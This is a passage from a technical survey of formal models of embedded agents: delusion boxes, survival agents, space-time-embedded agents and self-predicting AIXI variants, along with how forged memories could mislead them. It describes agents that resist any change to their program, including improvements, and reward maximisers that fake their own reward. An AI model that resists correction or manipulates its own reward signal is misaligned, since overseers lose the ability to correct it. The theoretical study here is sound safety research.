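They define a survival agent as one that gets utility 1 at every step where its program is still the original, $c_t = c_0$, and 0 otherwise. They then argue that, in a simplified case, a reward maximiser with a delusion box has the same utility function:

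1. The environment can either leave the reward maximiser's program alone or replace it with a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and makes the box show a reward of 0.
2. If the program is intact and the agent acts optimally, it sets the box to show a reward of 1.
3. The reward is therefore 1 exactly when the program is intact, which is the survival agent's utility.

The box must also let through enough true information for the agent to see threats coming. Ring and Orseau argue for this result without a full proof, and only for agents that already know their environment. They think learning agents will behave similarly.

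If the simpleton program that replaces the agent also set the box to 1, the reward would be 1 with or without the replacement, and the reward maximiser would have no reason to preserve itself. In general, if the replacement earns $r_0$ per step, survival is worth $1 - r_0$ per step to the reward maximiser but always 1 to the survival agent. The survival agent would resist even an improvement to its program, because any change counts as death.

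The survival agent can also become overcautious. For example, the environment might delete its program for one step whenever it takes action 0. Once the agent considers this likely enough, it never takes action 0 again, so it won't find out if the danger has passed. The prediction seeker can't see threats to its program while it uses the box. The knowledge seeker also needs to survive, but survival alone gives it no utility, so Ring and Orseau argue that it does not reduce to a survival agent.

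In this model, the outside computer runs the current program on the real history $h$, so the environment can rewrite the program but not the history that the program receives. This is the reverse of the 2012 memory model. The environment could still create a false memory by installing a program that ignores $h$ and acts on an invented history stored in its own text.

### Program and memory as one object

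Orseau and Ring drop this separation in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*. The program and memory of a "space-embedded" agent together form its policy $\pi_t$, and the environment can rewrite all of it. The policy receives only the latest observation, so anything the agent is to remember has to be inside its next policy. Each step works as follows:

1. The policy $\pi_t$ outputs $a_t$, which contains an ordinary action and a proposed next policy.
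2. The environment outputs $o_t$, which contains an ordinary observation $o'_t$ and the actual next policy, $\pi_{t+1}$. It may ignore the proposal.

The value of a policy is

$$V(\pi_t, ao_{\prec t}) := \sum_{a_t} \pi_t(a_t \mid o'_{t-1}) \sum_{o_t} \rho(o_t \mid ao_{\prec t}a_t)\left[\gamma_t\, u(ao_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{t+1}, ao_{1:t})\right].$$

AIXI's value function has a maximum inside the brackets, because AIXI assumes that it will choose the best action at the next step. This formula has none, because the agent's next choice depends on whatever policy the environment has left in place. The only maximisation is over the first policy:

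$$\pi^* := \arg\max_{\pi_1} V(\pi_1, \lambda).$$

The history $ao_{\prec t}$ in the formula is the real one. The agent may not know this history, because the formula describes how an outside observer would evaluate the agent, not a calculation the agent performs.

This approach can still favour policies that protect the agent's memory. Suppose a record of which lever gives reward is worth 2 in future reward if it is right and 1 if it is wrong, and each stored copy has an independent 10% chance of corruption. A policy that keeps one copy has an expected value of 1.9. A policy that keeps three copies and follows the majority fails only if at least two are corrupt, which has a probability of 0.028, so its expected value is 1.972. If making the extra copies reduces reward by less than 0.072, the designer should choose the second policy, even though the agent has no beliefs about tampering.

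This comparison, like the ranking of stochastic policies in the memory model, takes place before the agent starts. It therefore avoids the regress, but it gives no probability that the agent's present memory is true. Orseau and Ring also don't require the agent to reason about itself. The best policy may or may not do so, depending on what works in its environment.

### Why no reinforcement learner is best everywhere

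If the environment can read the agent's program, no reinforcement learner is asymptotically as good as every other in all environments. Orseau and Ring prove this by showing that for any agent $\pi$, there is an environment that always gives $\pi$ a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1. The gap is 1 at every step, so $\pi$ cannot close it by learning.

In the standard model, the environment receives only an agent's actions, so agents that act identically get the same reward. An environment that can read an agent's program can reward such agents differently. Changing a line that has no effect on behaviour could raise an agent's reward from 0 to 1. The agent can't avoid this by changing its program after it starts, because the environment can record the original program at the first step.

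The theorem rules out only a guarantee that holds in every environment. Some policies can still have a much higher average value than others. An environment that punishes one complicated program has to contain a description of that program, so a prior that favours simplicity gives it very little weight.

An environment can reward or punish an agent for what its memory contains. The argument that a reward maximiser gains nothing by falsifying old records therefore holds only if the environment doesn't respond to the contents of those records.

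### An agent that the environment computes

In the space-embedded model, a separate machine still runs the agent's program. A "space-time-embedded" agent has no such machine. The environment computes the agent along with everything else, so it also determines how much computation the agent gets. The value function becomes

$$V(\pi_{\prec t}) := \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{\prec t})\left[\gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\right].$$

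The model replaces actions and observations with a single sequence of states $\pi_1, \pi_2, \ldots$ of the part of the environment where the agent began, and $\rho$ gives the probability of each next state. The designer chooses $\pi_1$, which can be at most $\tilde l$ bits long. A limit of 20 bits allows about two million possible agents, and the best is the one with the highest value.

Orseau and Ring give the example of a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to fixed rules. The agent begins as a square block of cells. Its utility is 1 as long as a certain pattern, its "heart", survives. Moving patterns from elsewhere on the grid can destroy the heart, so the best initial block is the one that keeps the heart intact longest on average. If the block is large enough, it may need to learn about its surroundings and react to them to do this. After the first few steps, there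 may be no clear boundary between the agent and the rest of the grid.

The space-time-embedded model can express any change to an agent's memory, but it doesn't distinguish tampering from ordinary operation. The environment changes bits both to store a true observation for the agent and to destroy one. To call one change remembering and the other tampering, we need a rule for reading the bits as a record and a true history to compare the record with. Unlike the space-time-embedded model, the 2012 memory model specifies both.

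Wyeth and Hutter accept that this model seems to capture all the problems of embedded agents, but object that it makes too few assumptions to be clearly useful as a theory of intelligence. The study of memory supports their objection, because the proof that some histories are counterfeit relies on a fixed policy and a record of its actions, and the equation for space-time-embedded agents contains neither. Orseau and Ring partly concede this, saying that we know far too little about $\rho$, which stands for the universe we live in, and that hiding the exchange of actions and observations makes an agent's behaviour harder to analyse. The equation is better understood as a statement of what designers want than as a prediction of what an agent will do.

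### Variants of AIXI that predict their own actions

Other models keep AIXI's record of actions and observations but drop its assumption that actions come from outside the world it predicts. AIXI does not treat a recorded action that it would never have chosen as evidence of forgery, but an agent that predicts its own actions can find that action surprising.

For example, suppose an agent has two possible actions, and its history records three actions that its policy would each choose with probability 0.01. If someone had rewritten those entries at random, each would have a probability of 0.5. Together, the three entries multiply the odds in favour of rewriting by $50^3$, or 125,000. If the agent began by giving this rewriting a probability of 1/1000, it should now give it about 99%, whereas AIXI would not change its belief at all.

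**Reflective AIXI** uses a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult the device. Ordinary AIXI can't represent a world that contains itself, because it is too hard to compute to belong to the class of environments it considers. The oracle removes this limitation by making the agent and its environments equally hard to compute. Wyeth and Hutter consider this an excellent approach to embedded agents, partly because a program can approximate one such oracle ever more closely. They think its main weakness is that the agent still has unlimited computing power.

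The same change makes forgery easier. The ideal knowledge seeker was supposed to be hard to fool because no program in its class could predict it. A forger with a reflective oracle can calculate the probabilities of the agent's actions and invent a history whose actions match them. The agent could not then identify the forgery from the actions alone.

Self-AIXI has separate beliefs about its environment, which it updates from its observations, and about its own policy, which it updates from its actions. A strange action therefore changes what it believes about itself, but not directly what it believes about the world. Wyeth and Hutter see this independence as a restriction. In *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, Wyeth (2025) argues that the restriction matters less when reflective oracles are available, because separate and joint beliefs then assign the same probabilities up to a constant factor.

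**Joint AIXI**, which Wyeth and Hutter analysed in 2025, predicts actions and observations as one sequence. If $\nu_i$ is one hypothesis about the whole sequence, with prior weight $w_i$, its weight after a history and the agent's next action is proportional to

$$w_i\, \nu_i(ao_{\prec t}\, a_t).$$

In joint AIXI, a hypothesis gains weight if it predicts the agent's actions well, even if it doesn't improve predictions of the observations. The agent can therefore predict observations badly. Wyeth and Hutter consider an environment whose observations copy the agent's actions, and they prove that for some sequence of actions, joint AIXI's probability for the correct observations falls to zero. AIXI's probability would stay above a fixed positive number, because the copying environment is one of those it considers.

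No program can print that whole sequence of actions, so a computable forger could not write it into a record by following a rule. Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether joint AIXI would ever choose it. They prove that the problem goes away in deterministic environments if the agent rescales its probabilities to sum to 1, which those of the universal mixture otherwise don't. The question is still open for environments that involve chance.

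*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) gives the agent beliefs about whole universes, each of which includes the agent, its surroundings and any other agents. The agent's actions are then evidence about other agents that resemble it. If it plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of itself, its decision to cooperate is evidence that the copy will too. A prior that favours simplicity encourages this reasoning, because a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents.

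### What an uncharacteristic action is evidence of

Wyeth gives an example in which an agent clearly benefits from predicting its own actions. A robot has to clean up a nuclear disaster site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits and makes it misbehave. Suppose cleaning a room gives a reward of 10, but half the time the robot malfunctions and does damage instead, for a reward of $-20$. AIXI values entering the room at 10, because it plans to clean and assumes that it will do so. It makes the same mistake however often it has failed before. An agent that predicts its own behaviour values entering at $5 - 10 = -5$ and stays out.

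Wyeth calls his version of such an agent self-reflective AIXI. It uses a reflective oracle to predict actions and observations jointly, and it plans only one step ahead:

$$\pi_S(h_{<t}) \in \arg\max_{a_t}\, \mathbf{E}\left[\sum_{i \ge t} \gamma_i r_i \,\Big|\, h_{<t}\, a_t\right].$$

Here $h_{<t}$ is the history before step $t$. The agent chooses its present action but predicts its later ones from experience, so it can account for times when something else will control its actions.

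Another of Wyeth's examples shows a drawback of this. An agent wants to swim to a nearby island, and would get 0.5 by staying, 1 by swimming and 0 by drowning. It should jump in only if it thinks there is more than a 50% chance that it will swim once it is in the water. The agent is an excellent swimmer and would certainly choose to swim, but it may never find this out. Wyeth offered a theorem that an agent with enough trust in itself behaves almost optimally, but later added a note that the proof is broken and that he doubts the theorem is true as stated.

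The radiation example also shows how these agents would misread a forged record. When the history contains an action that the policy would not have chosen, something may have interfered with the agent when it acted, or the agent may have acted normally and someone may have changed the entry afterwards. The formulas for joint AIXI and self-reflective AIXI take $h_{<t}$ as the real history, so they allow for the first explanation but not, in general, the second. A forger could therefore make the robot avoid a safe room by inserting false malfunctions into its record of that room, whereas AIXI would still be willing to enter after the same entries.

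The exception is a record whose entries are false from the start and never change, because an agent can still learn to predict it as one growing sequence. The convergence guarantee that Meulemans and colleagues use for their embedded agents also comes from Bayesian sequence prediction, so it depends on a history that only grows.

Wyeth also describes "hardened" AIXI, which at every step recalculates the past actions its policy would have chosen instead of relying on its record of them. This protects it from false records of its actions but not from false observations. It also makes the policy check useless, because the recalculated history always passes. In the toy case, the record (0,0) (1,0) (1,0) fails the check because of its third action. A reward maximiser that recalculated its actions would change the record to (0,0) (1,0) (0,0), which passes, but the false observation at step 2 would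 remain.

A self-predicting agent that allowed for false histories would have to treat its memory state as evidence, as the modification-aware agent does. If it used its own policy's probabilities for its past actions, instead of assuming those actions were random, its policy and its beliefs would depend on each other. Reflective oracles can make such circular definitions consistent, so they might work here. The published formulas for joint and self-reflective AIXI don't use them this way.

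| Model | Where memory sits | Can the environment rewrite the past record? | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard AIXI | Outside the environment | No | The agent trusts its whole record |
| 2012 memory model | In the environment's latest output | Yes, but not the program | The agent can detect some forgeries, but others always pass |
| External memory | In storage with its own writing rule | Yes, using only visible information | The agent can also write false entries itself |
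| Artifacts | Partly in marks on the world | The model covers noisy marks, not forged internal memory | A reliable mark can expose a missing observation |
| Private memory | In private notes, beside an intact history | No | The notes make no difference to behaviour |
| Writable program | In an intact history outside the environment | Only by installing a program that ignores it | With a delusion box, a reward maximiser can act like a survival agent |
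| Space-embedded agent | Inside the policy, within the environment | Yes, along with the program | No reinforcement learner is as good as every other everywhere |
| Space-time-embedded agent | In the environment's own state | Yes, but nothing marks a change as tampering | Few predictions without more knowledge of the environment |
| Reflective AIXI | In a growing history | No | Environments in its class can predict the agent |
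| Self-AIXI | In a growing history | No | Strange actions change beliefs about the agent's policy |
| Joint AIXI | In a growing history | No | Actions count as evidence about the world, which can mislead |
| Self-reflective AIXI | In a growing history | No, but it can override actions | The agent learns where it is likely to misbehave |
| Embedded universal predictive intelligence | In a growing history, for the convergence guarantee | Not within that guarantee | The agent's actions are evidence about similar agents |
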